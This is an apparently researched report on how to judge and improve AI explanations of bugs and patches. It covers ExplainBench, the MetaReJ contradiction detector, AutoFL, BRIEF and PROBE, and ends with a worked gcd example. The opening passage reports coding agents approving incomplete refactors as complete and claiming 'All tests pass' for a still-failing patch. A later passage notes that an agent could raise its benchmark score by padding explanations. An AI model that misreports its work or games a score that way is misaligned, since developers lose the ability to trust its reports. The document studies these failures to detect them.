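Other agents have similar trouble judging whether work is finished. assay's *Agent Refactor Reporting* describes tests on a company's real TypeScript code. The agents received a finished refactor (a change to the code's structure that should not alter its behaviour) and a log in which an earlier session had approved it. The researchers had removed one check that affected the program's behaviour. When the refactor had only moved code to new files, the agents restored the check in all 36 sessions. When it was a rewrite of 2,782 lines, 12 models restored the check in only 8 of 74 sessions, and agents often approved the incomplete work as complete. The researchers suspect that the agents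 did better on the moved code because they could compare the old and new versions side by side, though this wasn't tested separately.

### An agent that checks the explanation

Pan and colleagues built an audit agent to correct such claims. It runs more tests on the patched program, compares the results with the explanation and revises the text. For answer E, it could run the conversion on the Oslo address, get the `ArgumentException` and replace "All tests pass" with a statement that the conversion still fails.

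The audit agent improved the explanations of all five coding agents. According to ITBear, mini-SWE-agent's score for the intended behaviour of the whole program rose by 56.1%, and trae-agent's score for effects on one piece of code rose by 12%. These are probably relative gains, so a rise of 56.1% would, for example, take a score from 0.40 to 0.62. An audit cost about $0.05 on average.

ITBear also reports that the audit agent added a comparison of the program's behaviour before and after the patch in 46% of its edits, described what the patch left unchanged in 26%, and added unusual inputs in 5%. The before-and-after comparisons suit the benchmark well because they give the reader what the effect questions ask for. They have to be accurate to count towards the score, though, because the right answers come from running the code.

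Mini-SWE-agent's instructions hadn't asked for an explanation, so some of its gain may have come from the second request rather than the new tests. A follow-up message without new facts had also helped ChatDBG. Comparing the audit agent with a version that rewrites the explanation but can't run anything would show how much the tests contribute.

There is separate evidence that basing an account on recorded steps helps. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, a paper from September 2026, compares two ways to describe what an agent did. In the simple method, a model gets the record of the run and a request to explain it. In the other, it works from a structured version of the record that covers each step. Human raters rated the simple accounts positively for completeness in 73% of cases, but in 46% they disagreed that the account was faithful to the record. Overall, they rated 31%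 of the simple accounts positively, compared with 97% of the structured ones. The comparison covers only 26 runs, but the difference is large.

An accurate explanation of a patch that doesn't work still leaves the developer with the bug. If the audit agent finds that the conversion fails, the coding agent could also use the test result to try again. AutoCodeSherpa similarly uses its tests to reject incorrect patches. A developer deciding whether to accept a patch may find the failed test more useful than the improved explanation.

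The longer explanations may also help GPT-5 mini more than they would help a developer. The score counts correct answers regardless of the explanation's length, so an agent could raise it by listing dozens of values from the run. GPT-5 mini would find the one it needs, but a developer might stop reading before reaching it.

### Guessing, familiar code and missing cases

A reader can sometimes answer correctly without the explanation. In question 1, most programmers would choose (a) because converting an address to text and back should give the same address. Question 3 is harder to guess, at least for someone who hasn't seen `ToJson`. If the real questions follow this pattern, some of the gap between the whole program and one piece of code comes from the questions, not the explanations.

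The reader may also know the code already. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes the benchmark as focused on simple bug fixes in familiar open-source repositories. A model that remembers how a well-known function works, or even the developers' fix, can fill gaps in a vague explanation. Using GPT-5 mini reduces this problem but can't remove it. To measure the effect of prior knowledge, one can give the reader the same questions without an explanation and subtract that score from the score with one.

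Then there is plain guessing. Let k be the share of questions that the reader can answer from the explanation. Suppose it guesses at random among four options whenever it can't, and never admits that it lacks information. Its expected score is then

```
score = k + (1 − k) / 4
```

For OpenHands, this gives a k of 0.14 on questions about one piece of code, where it scored 0.353, and 0.63 on questions about the whole program, where it scored 0.723. If the reader never guesses, k equals the score. The true values are probably between these estimates and the scores, since the reader can choose "not enough information" instead of guessing. Random guessing can't explain the gap between the two question types, because correcting for it makes the gap larger.

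Multiple-choice questions can miss differences between explanations, particularly when the questions are easy. In *Exploring the Value of Diverse LLM Explanations in Introductory Programming*, a 2026 study, students who read varied explanations answered 88.8% of such questions correctly, compared with 87.8% for those who read generic explanations. When students answered in their own words, those who had read varied explanations did 7.74% better. Scores in ExplainBench are much lower, which leaves more room for differences to appear, but an answer in the reader's own words could still reveal a misunderstanding that none of the listed options covers.

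The 203 excluded issues are another source of uncertainty. The developers' own patch failed the tests in 13, and the tracing code changed how the program behaved in 67. Others had technical problems with the test framework or produced too much data, with one trace reaching 70 gigabytes. According to Sina, the researchers checked that the exclusions caused no statistically significant bias. But the method can't assess bugs that tracing disturbs or that take extremely long runs to reproduce, and those may be among the hardest to explain.

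The scores also describe agents that were some months old when the benchmark appeared in July 2026, because Pan and colleagues needed published records of their runs. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) notes that OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. Ganhotra also lists contamination (test problems appearing in a model's training data) and errors in the reference answers among the problems with coding benchmarks. Contamination can affect ExplainBench in two ways, because both the agent that explains a bug and the model that reads the explanation may have seen the code before. A company that wants to test a current agent could avoid much of this by using bugs from its own private code. It would need the developers' fixes and would have to write a property-based test for each bug.

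## Detecting wrong explanations through contradictions

ExplainBench takes its correct answers from the developers' fix, and the participants in the rubric study had a description of the true root cause. A developer with a new bug has neither, but can ask the assistant more questions. If two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, so a contradiction may expose a wrong explanation even when nobody knows the right one.

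Nguyen Tung and colleagues built a detector called MetaReJ on this idea and published it in October 2026. To test it, they needed explanations that people had already judged.

### 1,756 labelled explanations

The explanations came from three systems that repair code and explain their patches. Two annotators, who could see the developers' patch, judged each explanation independently. Each judgment took about three minutes on average. Cohen's kappa was 0.78, which is good agreement for this kind of task.

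| Repair system | Model | Explanations | Judged incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkRepair | CodeLlama 13B | 431 | 87.5% |
| ReinFix | GPT-4o | 711 | 57.1% |
| MORepair | CodeLlama 13B | 614 | 70.7% |
| All three | | 1,756 | 69.3% |

The 69.3% error rate comes from CodeLlama 13B, a small model from 2023, and GPT-4o, from 2024, so it doesn't describe current assistants. The newer models Farrag tested almost always identified the bug in short programs, but three quarters of the explanations in this study concern real Java bugs from Defects4J, which are harder. Even with GPT-6 Luna, ReinFix on its own correctly repaired only about a quarter of such bugs. Current models' error rate on bugs like these is probably well below 69%, but this study gives no estimate of it.

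### Asking the same question again

The simplest way to look for contradictions is to repeat the question. SelfCheckGPT does this and measures how well the new answers support the first. It can work when the model is guessing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use the term "confabulation" for a wrong answer that changes with irrelevant details, such as the random numbers used to generate the text. A model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, for example, sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a different one. They group the sampled answers by meaning, so that different wordings of one answer don't count as disagreement, and then measure how widely the answers spread over the groups. They point out that this doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong, for example because it learned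 a common misconception in training.

*Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) describes a false answer that ChatGPT gave to a legal question. ChatGPT mostly repeated the answer when asked again, so SelfCheckGPT gave it a score of only 0.1, where 1 means that it is probably false. The paper's own method, MetaQA, gave it a score of 1. MetaQA has the model rewrite its answer as sentences with the same meaning and sentences with the opposite meaning, then judge separately whether each sentence is true.

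Rewording is less useful for bug explanations. Answer B claimed that gcd's base case tests the wrong variable. "The function checks the wrong variable before it stops" makes the same claim, so a model that accepted the original will probably accept this version too. "The stopping condition looks at a instead of b" would be a new claim because it names the variables. MetaReJ therefore changes the program instead of rewording the explanation.

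### How MetaReJ questions the model

Software testers use metamorphic testing when they don't know a program's correct output. They check whether its outputs for related inputs are consistent with each other. *METAMON* (2025), a paper on inconsistencies between code and its documentation, gives the example of a program that squares numbers, which should return the same result for a number and its negative. If it returns different results for 7 and −7, the tester can tell that it is faulty without knowing that the correct answer is 49.

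MetaReJ applies this to explanations. One of its examples is JacksonCore-8, a Defects4J bug in Jackson, a Java library for reading and writing JSON. The library collects text in pieces called segments, and this function, shortened here, returns the text as an array of characters:

```
public char[] getTextBuffer() {
    if (_inputStart >= 0) return _inputBuffer;
    // two similar checks for text that is stored elsewhere
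    if (!_hasSegments) return _currentSegment;    // may be null
    return contentsAsArray();
}
```

If someone resets a new buffer to empty and then calls the function, no segment exists yet, so `_currentSegment` is null, Java's marker for a missing object. The caller crashes when it tries to use the array. A later version of the library returns an empty array in this case.

ReinFix correctly explained that the null check was missing. ThinkRepair claimed that the function shouldn't return `_currentSegment` when there is only one segment, although that is where the text is. Its patch was plausible but incorrect. MetaReJ tests such an explanation in four steps:

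1. It rewrites the faulty function in many ways. It has 40 kinds of change that keep the behaviour, such as swapping two branches and negating the condition, and 20 that alter it, such as deleting a statement. It runs the tests on every variant. A variant that should keep the bug must fail the same tests as the original, and one that should change the bug must fail different tests.
2. It picks five variants of each type. To get a varied selection, it sorts them into groups of similar code and takes one from each group.
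3. For each of the ten variants, it shows the model the original function, the model's own patch and the variant, and asks how to fix the variant.
4. It shows the same model the original function with each of the ten new explanations and asks whether the explanation applies. The model can answer only "Yes", "No" or "Not Sure".

An explanation of a variant with the same bug should also apply to the original, and an explanation of a variant with a different bug should not. An answer that breaks either rule is a violation and counts as one point. A "Not Sure" answer counts as half a point.

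```
violation score = (violations + 0.5 × "Not Sure" answers) / 10
```

MetaReJ flags the original explanation as incorrect if the score is above 0.5.

For JacksonCore-8, Nguyen Tung and colleagues print one variant of each type. The first rewrites the function with nested `if` and `else` blocks, and the second changes `_inputStart >= 0` to `_inputStart > 0`. ThinkRepair rejected its explanation of the first and accepted its explanation of the second, so it broke both rules. ReinFix broke neither. In a full run there are ten answers, and ThinkRepair's might look like this (the answers are invented):

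| Variants | Expected | Answers | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five with the same bug | Yes | Yes, Yes, Yes, No, Not Sure | 1.5 |
| Five with a different bug | No | Yes, Yes, Yes, Yes, No | 4 |

The score is 5.5 / 10 = 0.55, so MetaReJ flags the explanation. If the model had answered "Yes" instead of "Not Sure", the score would have been exactly 0.5 and the explanation would have passed. A model that gives the same answer to all ten questions, whichever answer it is, also scores 0.5, so its explanation passes too.

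The second JacksonCore-8 variant shows a weakness in the rule for changed bugs. Changing `>=` to `>` adds a bug but leaves the missing null check in place. A thorough explanation of this variant would mention both problems, and the missing null check also applies to the original. A model that answers "Yes" for this reason is arguably right, but MetaReJ counts the answer as a violation.

The prompts that Nguyen Tung and colleagues print also leave out the original explanation. The model receives its patch in step 3 and the new explanations in step 4. Answers C and D about gcd propose the same corrected line, so MetaReJ would use the same questions for both and give them practically the same score, although only C is correct. The score depends on how well the model handles the bug and its patch, so it can reveal a wrong explanation only when the model also handles these poorly.

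### Results against resampling and paraphrasing

Four measures describe how well a detector works:

- Precision is the share of flagged explanations that really are incorrect.
- Recall is the share of incorrect explanations that the detector flags.
- Specificity is the share of correct explanations that it leaves alone.
- The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) combines all four possible outcomes. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that does no better than chance.

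With TP and FN for the incorrect explanations that the detector flags and misses, and TN and FP for the correct ones that it passes and flags, the formula is

```
MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))
```

| Repair system | Detector | Precision | Recall | Specificity | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkRepair | SelfCheckGPT | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.05 |
| ThinkRepair | MetaQA | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.61 | −0.02 |
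| ThinkRepair | MetaReJ | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| ReinFix | SelfCheckGPT | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| ReinFix | MetaQA | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| ReinFix | MetaReJ | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.43 |
| MORepair | SelfCheckGPT | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| MORepair | MetaQA | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.51 | −0.01 |
| MORepair | MetaReJ | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.39 |

The paper gives MetaReJ's precision on MORepair as 0.91, but its recall and specificity imply the 0.86 in the table.

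MetaReJ is clearly better than the two older methods, which are close to chance on ThinkRepair and MORepair. The 333.3% improvement in MCC reported in the abstract is a rise from 0.09 to 0.39, and almost any gain would be a large percentage of such a small starting value. The precision figures make all the detectors look better than they are, because most of the explanations are wrong. Flagging every ThinkRepair explanation as wrong would give a precision of 0.87.

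Changing the program isn't enough by itself to detect wrong explanations. When Nguyen Tung and colleagues had SelfCheckGPT compare the original explanation with explanations of MetaReJ's program variants, SelfCheckGPT's MCC fell below zero on ReinFix and MORepair. It flagged most of the correct explanations as wrong, probably because an explanation of a different bug differs from the original one. The choice of variants also matters. When MetaReJ picked them at random instead of from groups of similar code, its MCC on ThinkRepair dropped from 0.34 to 0.04.

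In another version, Claude Opus 4.5 took over step 4. Although Claude is far stronger than the older models under test, the MCC fell to 0.25 on ThinkRepair, 0.29 on ReinFix and 0.36 on MORepair, mainly because more correct explanations were flagged. Perhaps the older models had explained some variants badly even when they had explained the original well, and Claude detected these errors. The study doesn't compare MetaReJ with the obvious alternative of giving Claude the code and the original explanation and asking whether the explanation is right. That would take one call per explanation, while MetaReJ takes 20 calls and about 30,000 tokens.

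### When most explanations are right

A detector's precision depends on how many explanations are wrong to begin with. On the ReinFix results, MetaReJ had a recall of 0.50 and a specificity of 0.91. At those rates, if only 100 of 1,000 explanations were wrong, it would flag 50 of the wrong ones and 81 (9%) of the 900 correct ones.

```
precision = 50 / (50 + 81) = 0.38
```

So more than six in ten warnings would concern correct explanations. The next table repeats the calculation for other error rates:

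| Explanations that are wrong | Precision of the warnings | Wrong among those not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 57% (as in the ReinFix data) | 88% | 42% |
| 30% | 70% | 19% |
| 10% | 38% | 6% |
| 2% | 10% | 1% |

At an error rate of 10%, a flagged explanation is almost four times as likely to be wrong as an average one, so a team could still use the warnings to decide which explanations to check first. Hiding flagged explanations from developers, which is what Nguyen Tung and colleagues mean by filtering, would discard more correct explanations than wrong ones.

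All this assumes that recall and specificity stay the same for a better model, which is far from certain.

### Is checking easier than explaining?

Nguyen Tung and colleagues justify MetaReJ with an argument from the theory of computation. Writing a correct explanation is harder than checking one, because the model has to find it among a huge number of possible texts instead of examining a single text. A model that wrote a correct explanation should therefore be able to check it, and one that fails at the check probably wrote an incorrect explanation. From this they derive that the violation score is a lower bound on the probability that the explanation is incorrect.

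The derivation requires the assumption to hold without exception. If it did, a single violation would prove an explanation wrong, and the threshold of 0.5 would be unnecessary. In the data, the assumption holds most of the time. Correct explanations had an average violation score of 0.10, compared with 0.73 for incorrect ones.

Even these averages may be too favourable. The paper reports a spread of 0.12 around the 0.10 average for correct explanations. If that spread is a standard deviation, at most 8% of correct explanations can have scored above 0.5, but the reported specificities imply that MetaReJ flagged about 17% of them.

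How strongly a violation suggests that an explanation is wrong also depends on the share of explanations that are incorrect. At 69% incorrect, only about 6% of violations come from correct explanations, so a violation looks like strong evidence. If 10% were incorrect and the two averages stayed the same, correct explanations would produce 55% of the violations.

Other research gives mixed support for the assumption. *The Future of Facts* (2026), a paper on how models learn facts, compares generating and verifying an answer to recalling and recognizing something. It also cites one experiment that found no gap between the two abilities on factual questions and another in which models generated better than they verified. In MetaReJ, the format of step 4 may make checking harder than necessary, because the model must give its verdict without writing out its reasoning. In Mahmud's study of hardware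 reviews, models that normally give short answers were less accurate when the verdict came first.

The assumption is that models with a correct explanation should pass the checks. MetaReJ also depends on models with a wrong explanation failing them, and about a quarter of the time they don't. If a model explains a bug wrongly but answers the follow-up questions correctly, MetaReJ doesn't flag the explanation. A model may even carry out the check that reveals a flaw and still reach the wrong conclusion. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 did this on 14 of 30 engineering problems that contained a hidden flaw.

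### Models that are wrong every time

According to Nguyen Tung and colleagues, MetaReJ most often misses an incorrect explanation because the model keeps producing arguments for it. Their example is Lang-12, a bug in a Java function that builds a random string. The caller can supply an array of allowed characters, and the function doesn't properly check whether that array is empty. ThinkRepair attributed the bug to a different line, `if (start == 0 && end == 0)`, and changed `&&` to `||`.

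One variant kept the bug and only tidied up the code. ThinkRepair again explained that `&&` should be `||`, and when asked whether this applied to the original, it answered "Yes". Another variant lacked the whole `if` block. ThinkRepair suggested adding a new block and answered "No" when asked whether that applied to the original. Both answers follow the rules, so they add nothing to the violation score, even though the diagnosis was false throughout.

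*Large Language Models for Fault Localization* (2025) measures accuracy and consistency separately. The study ran each model 13 times per bug and scored whether at least one run named exactly the right lines and whether all the runs named the same lines. A model that names the same wrong line 13 times is perfectly consistent. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) uses a test close to step 4, in which a model produces something that should meet a criterion and later judges whether it does. Agreement between the output and the judgment shows that the model applies the criterion consistently, but the model may still have misunderstood it.

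Consistent errors are common. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined sets of 50 answers to the same question from GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions of it. On one set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate. Agreement correlated with correctness for every model, but the link was weak, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59.

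Better models may not solve this problem. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if 15 further answers all mean the same as the first. In the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their errors. On self-consistent errors, the method of Farquhar and colleagues did little better than guessing, and often did worse. The MetaReJ results fit this pattern, with recall of 0.50 for ReinFix with GPT-4o and at least 0.70 for the two systems with the weaker CodeLlama. Three systems that differ in many other ways aren't enough to establish a trend, but a detector that looks for contradictions could well miss more of a current model's wrong explanations.

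A second model may help, because different models often make different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5 14B consistently got wrong. Tan and colleagues used this difference to improve detection by training a small classifier on the second model's internal activity as it processes the first model's answer. But Ding found that smaller GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain, so agreement between two companies' models doesn't prove that an answer is right either.

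Running the code can test an explanation without relying on any model's output. In Lang-12, a developer could call ThinkRepair's patched function with an empty character array. The function still tries to read a character at a random position in the array, and crashes.

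## What makes an explanation actionable

After reading an explanation, a developer can inspect a line, run a check, change the code or dismiss the report, and each action requires different information. To inspect the fault, the developer needs its location. To run a check, they need an input and a predicted result. For example, calling the patched Lang-12 function with an empty array takes a minute, but only a developer who already suspects that input will think to try it, so a good explanation would name it. To dismiss a report, the developer needs enough detail to see that its claim is false or that the bug doesn't matter.

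### Descriptive, contextual and actionable explanations

Porbeck and colleagues, whose rubric treats actionability as a yes-or-no criterion, cite a taxonomy of descriptive, contextual and actionable explanations. Adejumo and Johnson (2025), in *Explaining Code Risk in OSS*, proposed it for fault prediction, which estimates how likely a piece of code is to contain faults. The estimates rest on measurements such as the number of other classes that a class depends on. Newcomers to an open-source project often don't know what to make of these numbers, and the three types of explanation answer different questions about them:

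- A descriptive explanation defines the measurement in plain language and says why it matters.
- A contextual explanation says what the value means in this particular project.
- An actionable explanation gives concrete steps, such as which change to make first.

In the Java project Apache Camel, for example, the class `Exchange` depends on 448 other classes. The project average is 11.1, and `Exchange` is 19.4 standard deviations above it. Given these figures, ChatGPT-5 advised contributors not to add dependencies to the class. When it wasn't given the averages, it also flagged another measurement of `Exchange`, a value of 26, as a sign of "moderate complexity", although the average for that measurement is 21.2.

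The taxonomy applies fairly well to failing tests. A descriptive explanation of gcd's RecursionError would be that Python stops a function after about a thousand nested calls. A contextual one would add that gcd(14, 21) keeps calling itself with the same arguments, and an actionable one would tell the developer to swap them. Answer A, the generic reply, explains what the error means and gives advice about the recursion limit, but omits the context.

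Adejumo and Johnson illustrated the taxonomy with two classes and planned but did not run a user study, so there is no evidence yet that any of the three types helps. The taxonomy also doesn't assess whether an explanation is correct, so Answer B counts as actionable even though it wrongly blames gcd's base case.

### Clearer messages and successful repairs

An explanation can feel more helpful without leading to many more repairs. In *Beyond the Traceback*, Moraru, Biswas and Gadiraju (2026) gave 103 participants one of four short faulty Python programs and up to three attempts to fix it. Participants saw either Python's own error message, a short rewrite with a hint about the repair, or a longer rewrite that also discussed the likely cause. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, wrote both rewrites.

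Participants rated the short rewrites as clearer and less demanding than Python's original messages. Based on the published percentages, 21 of 35 participants fixed the program with Python's message, 25 of 35 with the short rewrite and 24 of 33 with the longer one. These differences aren't statistically significant, but groups of about 35 are too small to rule out a useful benefit. The study is better evidence against using ratings instead of measuring repairs than it is against the rewrites.

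For one of the four programs, Python's message pointed to the wrong line, while the rewrites pointed to the right one. Three of nine participants fixed this program with the original message, and 11 of 17 fixed it with a rewrite. These groups are very small, but the results suggest that a rewrite may help more by correcting the location than by improving the tone.

### AutoFL and what developers asked for

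In *A Quantitative and Qualitative Evaluation of LLM-Based Explainable Fault Localization*, Kang, An and Yoo (2023) interviewed professional developers who had just debugged with explanations from AutoFL, a tool that finds faulty methods and explains why they are faulty. AutoFL used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so its accuracy is only of historical interest.

AutoFL gives the model a failing test, the error message and the stack trace. It cuts the test off at the line that failed and removes assertions that already passed. The model can then call four functions. Two list the classes and methods that the failing test ran, and the other two return a method's code or documentation. After at most ten calls, the model explains step by step how the bug occurred, then names the faulty methods in a second answer.

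AutoFL repeats the whole process five times by default. Each run divides one vote among the methods it names, and AutoFL uses the highest average to measure confidence.

In the Java bug Lang-48, a test expects a library to treat the decimal numbers 2.0 and 2.00 as equal. AutoFL found the right method and blamed its use of `equals`. By the paper's account, the model's reason was that `equals` compares references (whether two variables point to the same object) instead of values. That isn't quite right. For Java's `BigDecimal` numbers, `equals` does compare values, but it also compares the number of decimal places. One line of code is enough to find this out:

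```
new BigDecimal("2.0").equals(new BigDecimal("2.0"))    // true
```

The two objects are separate, so comparing their references would return false. A developer who only inspects the faulty line won't notice the mistake, because the line looks the same under either explanation.

Kang, An and Yoo tested AutoFL on 798 real bugs, 353 in Java and 445 in Python. On the Java bugs, AutoFL with GPT-3.5 ranked a faulty method first about 20% more often than Ochiai, an older technique that compares which code the passing and failing tests run. The explanations were much weaker. Two of the researchers rated 300 of them, five for each of 60 Java bugs:

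- 20% accurately described why the bug occurred.
- 26% contained at least one inaccurate statement.
- 43% to 47% were "bland" (the paper gives both figures), meaning that they described the test and the methods without any analysis.
- 8% correctly described how to fix the bug.

For 57% of the bugs, at least one of the five explanations was accurate, but a developer would have to work out which one. AutoFL's confidence helped a little. Among explanations with a confidence of at least 0.75, 34% were accurate, compared with 10% of those below 0.25. However, the high-confidence explanations were also slightly more likely to contain an inaccurate statement (31% compared with 24%).

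The researchers also tried using tests to pick out the better explanations. GPT-3.5 read each explanation and wrote tests that should fail because of the bug, along with similar tests that should pass. The share of tests that behaved as intended correlated weakly with accuracy (0.24) and hardly at all with being wrong (0.04). When GPT-3.5 instead rated how useful each explanation was, its ratings correlated with accuracy (0.38) and nearly as much with being wrong (0.33). It seems to have given higher ratings to more detailed explanations, whether or not the details were correct.

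For the interviews, 16 developers from three companies spent about an hour on two bugs in pandas, a Python library for data analysis. They had the failing test, AutoFL's suspected locations and ten explanations per bug, half of them from GPT-4. Afterwards they described their ideal explanation:

| Wanted in an ideal explanation | Developers (of 16) |
|---|---|
| A suggested patch | 13 |
| The logic of the failure | 5 |
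| A clear template for the bug and the fix | 5 |
| What the code or test was meant to do | 4 |
| Real values from the run | 4 |

One of the developers who wanted real values had tracked the variables by hand while debugging. Eleven said ten explanations were too many and asked for a summary, though they were open to several if they differed in content. Order also matters, because seven developers read from top to bottom, so a wrong explanation at the top would get their attention first.

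Patches were popular, but they didn't always help. Four developers were confused by explanations that suggested changing the tests, and two lost time on patches or locations that weren't enough to fix the bug. In the Robin study, too, most participants rejected the patches that Copilot Chat offered. The interviews had no comparison group, so they can't show whether what developers wanted would have made them faster or more accurate.

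### Repair plans written for an agent

BRIEF, the system that writes repair plans for agents, raised RepairAgent's correct repairs with DeepSeek-V3.2 from 66 to 204 of 835 bugs. A plan has seven fields, filled in here with an invented example for gcd:

| Field | Plan for gcd |
|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Return the greatest common divisor of a and b |
| Documentation constraints | None beyond the purpose |
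| Code violations | The recursive call passes b on unchanged, so the calls never end |
| Test expectations | gcd(35, 21) returns 7 |
| Rules | The second argument must reach 0 |
| Fix targets | The recursive call in the last line |
| Fix direction | Modify the line, without adding or removing code |

The fix direction has its own field because language models tend to add code even when a repair requires deleting some. BRIEF receives the faulty method's location in advance and connects it to the required behaviour, so its results provide little evidence about the value of naming a location.

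The rise to 204 shows that the plans contained useful information that RepairAgent hadn't produced by itself. Su and colleagues didn't test the plans on human readers, so the result doesn't show whether a person would understand them or notice a false one. With the plans, RepairAgent averaged about 32 rounds of work per bug, at a cost of about seven cents, so a few wasted attempts hardly matter. A developer who spends an afternoon on a wrong plan loses much more.

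People and agents may also need different information. In *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents*, Bruno, Giagnorio and colleagues (2026) removed one type of information at a time from 65 bug reports that contained every main type. An agent then tried to repair each bug using GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash or MiniMax M2.5. The study reports the effects as odds ratios, where the odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. An odds ratio below 1 means that removing the information made success less likely.

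| Removed from the report | Odds ratio | Success rate, if it was 70% before |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to reproduce the bug and expected behaviour | 0.82 | 66% |
| Location | 0.78 | 65% |
| Suggested fix | 0.65 | 60% |
| Location and suggested fix | 0.42 | 50% |

The last column applies the ratios to a bug that the agent would otherwise repair 70% of the time. Only the lower two effects are statistically significant. The agents could apparently manage without the steps to reproduce the bug, which earlier research found important for human maintainers. An agent can run commands and recover some of this information from the code. It can also follow a suggested fix without knowing why the fix is right, but a developer who has to review and maintain the change needs to know why.

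### True reports that maintainers may not act on

A developer can also dismiss a report that is true. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller et al., 2026) compared the bugs that coding agents find with the bugs that maintainers fix. It used 20 open-source repositories as they stood on 1 January 2025 and collected 2,457 bugs already in them that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Agents with ten different models then searched the old versions for bugs, one small group of files at a time.

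The best run found 20.8% of the bugs that maintainers had fixed. At most 8.1% of the agent's findings in any of these runs matched one of those bugs. But a panel of model judges, instructed to demonstrate each bug by running the code, confirmed 84% of the other findings as real. In a human check, the verdicts matched the panel's on 93% of the findings that both sides had decided. Out of 100 typical findings, about 85 would therefore be real bugs, but maintainers would have fixed only about seven of them within 18 months.

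The agents also found different kinds of bugs from those the maintainers fixed. Wrong calculations or comparisons made up 18.5% of the agents' findings but 9.9% of the maintainers' fixes. Missing handling for a kind of input that the program was supposed to support accounted for 7.7% of the agents' findings and 18.0% of the maintainers' fixes. The maintainers also fixed more bugs that appear only in a particular environment or that someone has to spot by looking at the output.

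An unfixed bug may still be important. The maintainers never saw the agents' reports, and they may not have known about these bugs or had time to fix them. Paina and colleagues argue that if maintainers had only lacked time, the unfixed bugs would resemble the fixed ones. But maintainers hear mostly about bugs that users notice, so the difference between fixed and unfixed bugs may partly reflect visibility rather than importance. The results therefore don't show how many of the agents' reports maintainers would have accepted.

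In shorter lists, a larger share of the findings matched bugs that maintainers fixed. When GPT-5.6 Luna searched each repository in a single session, it reported 65 bugs in total, and 32% matched a maintainer's fix. When it worked through small groups of files, it reported 2,774, and 7% matched. The longer list contained far more of the bugs that maintainers fixed, but someone would have had to read many more reports to find them.

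A failing test partly establishes that a problem is relevant, because someone chose the input and wrote down the expected result. Without a failing test, the report has to explain why the problem is relevant. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026), a study of bug reports in open-source projects, found that maintainers rejected 23.53% of AI-generated reproducers (code or steps meant to trigger the bug), compared with 5.14% of others. A reproducer can run exactly as described and still fail to show a bug. Some AI-generated claims were made without accounting for the documentation, for instance by treating it as a bug that a function accepts input it was never meant to handle.

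### Six things to include

These studies suggest six contents for an explanation of a failing test. Most of the experimental support comes from repair agents:

| Content | Experimental support | Other reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Failing input and values | BRIEF led to far fewer repairs without the failing tests | Four of 16 developers wanted real values |
| Location | Removing it together with the suggested fix hurt agents; removing it alone had no clear effect | 13 of 16 developers said suspected locations would help, some with conditions |
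| Causal steps | None that tests them separately | Five of 16 developers wanted the logic of the failure |
| A check the reader can run | None that tests it separately | It can expose a false reason, as in Lang-48 |
| Proposed change | Removing suggested fixes hurt agents | 13 of 16 developers wanted a patch |
| What remains unverified | None | It tells the reader what to check before relying on the fix |

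Two studies with developers, Kang and colleagues' test of AutoSD and the Robin study, found benefits from several of these features together, but neither can show which features mattered.

The case for including causal steps and stating what is unverified rests mostly on reasoning rather than direct evidence. Causal steps let the developer judge whether a patch removes the root cause or only the symptom. Saying what is unverified takes one sentence and is useful because an agent's claim that all tests passed has turned out to be weak evidence that a patch works.

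Six items can also make an explanation too long. The more skilled participants in the study by Moraru and colleagues found the longer rewrites wordier than Python's own messages. For a small bug, each item needs at most a sentence.

### Completing answer C

Answer C, the correct explanation of the gcd bug, already contains the causal steps and the proposed change. It mentions the repeated call gcd(14, 21) but refers to the original input only as "the test input". It leaves the reader to work out which line to change. It offers no way to check the diagnosis before editing, and it says that the new line returns 7 without saying whether anyone ran it. A fuller version could read:

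> Answer G. `gcd(35, 21)` should return 7 but raises a RecursionError because the last line, `return gcd(a % b, b)`, passes `b` on unchanged. `b` stays at 21, so the check `b == 0` never succeeds. Adding `print(a, b)` at the start of the function and rerunning the test should confirm this by printing `35 21` once and then `14 21` repeatedly. Changing the last line to `return gcd(b, a % b)` should fix the bug. I traced this by hand for 35 and 21 and got 7, but I haven't run any tests. I also don't know whether negative inputs are allowed. With the change, `gcd(4, -6)` returns -2.

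The suggested check is useful because its result could contradict the diagnosis. If `b` changed between calls, answer G would be wrong. The same output rules out answer B, which would have the function stop when `a` reaches 0, because `a` stays at 14. Rerunning the test after the edit is still necessary, but it can't replace this check, because answer D proposes the same edit for a false reason and its patch would pass too.

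If the assistant can run code, it should do the check itself and report the output, which leaves less for the developer to verify.

The last two sentences of answer G concern a possible second bug. A greatest common divisor is usually defined as positive, so -2 is arguably wrong. The assistant can't tell from five lines of code whether this is worth fixing, because that depends on how the program uses gcd. A developer whose program only passes positive numbers can leave the code as it is.
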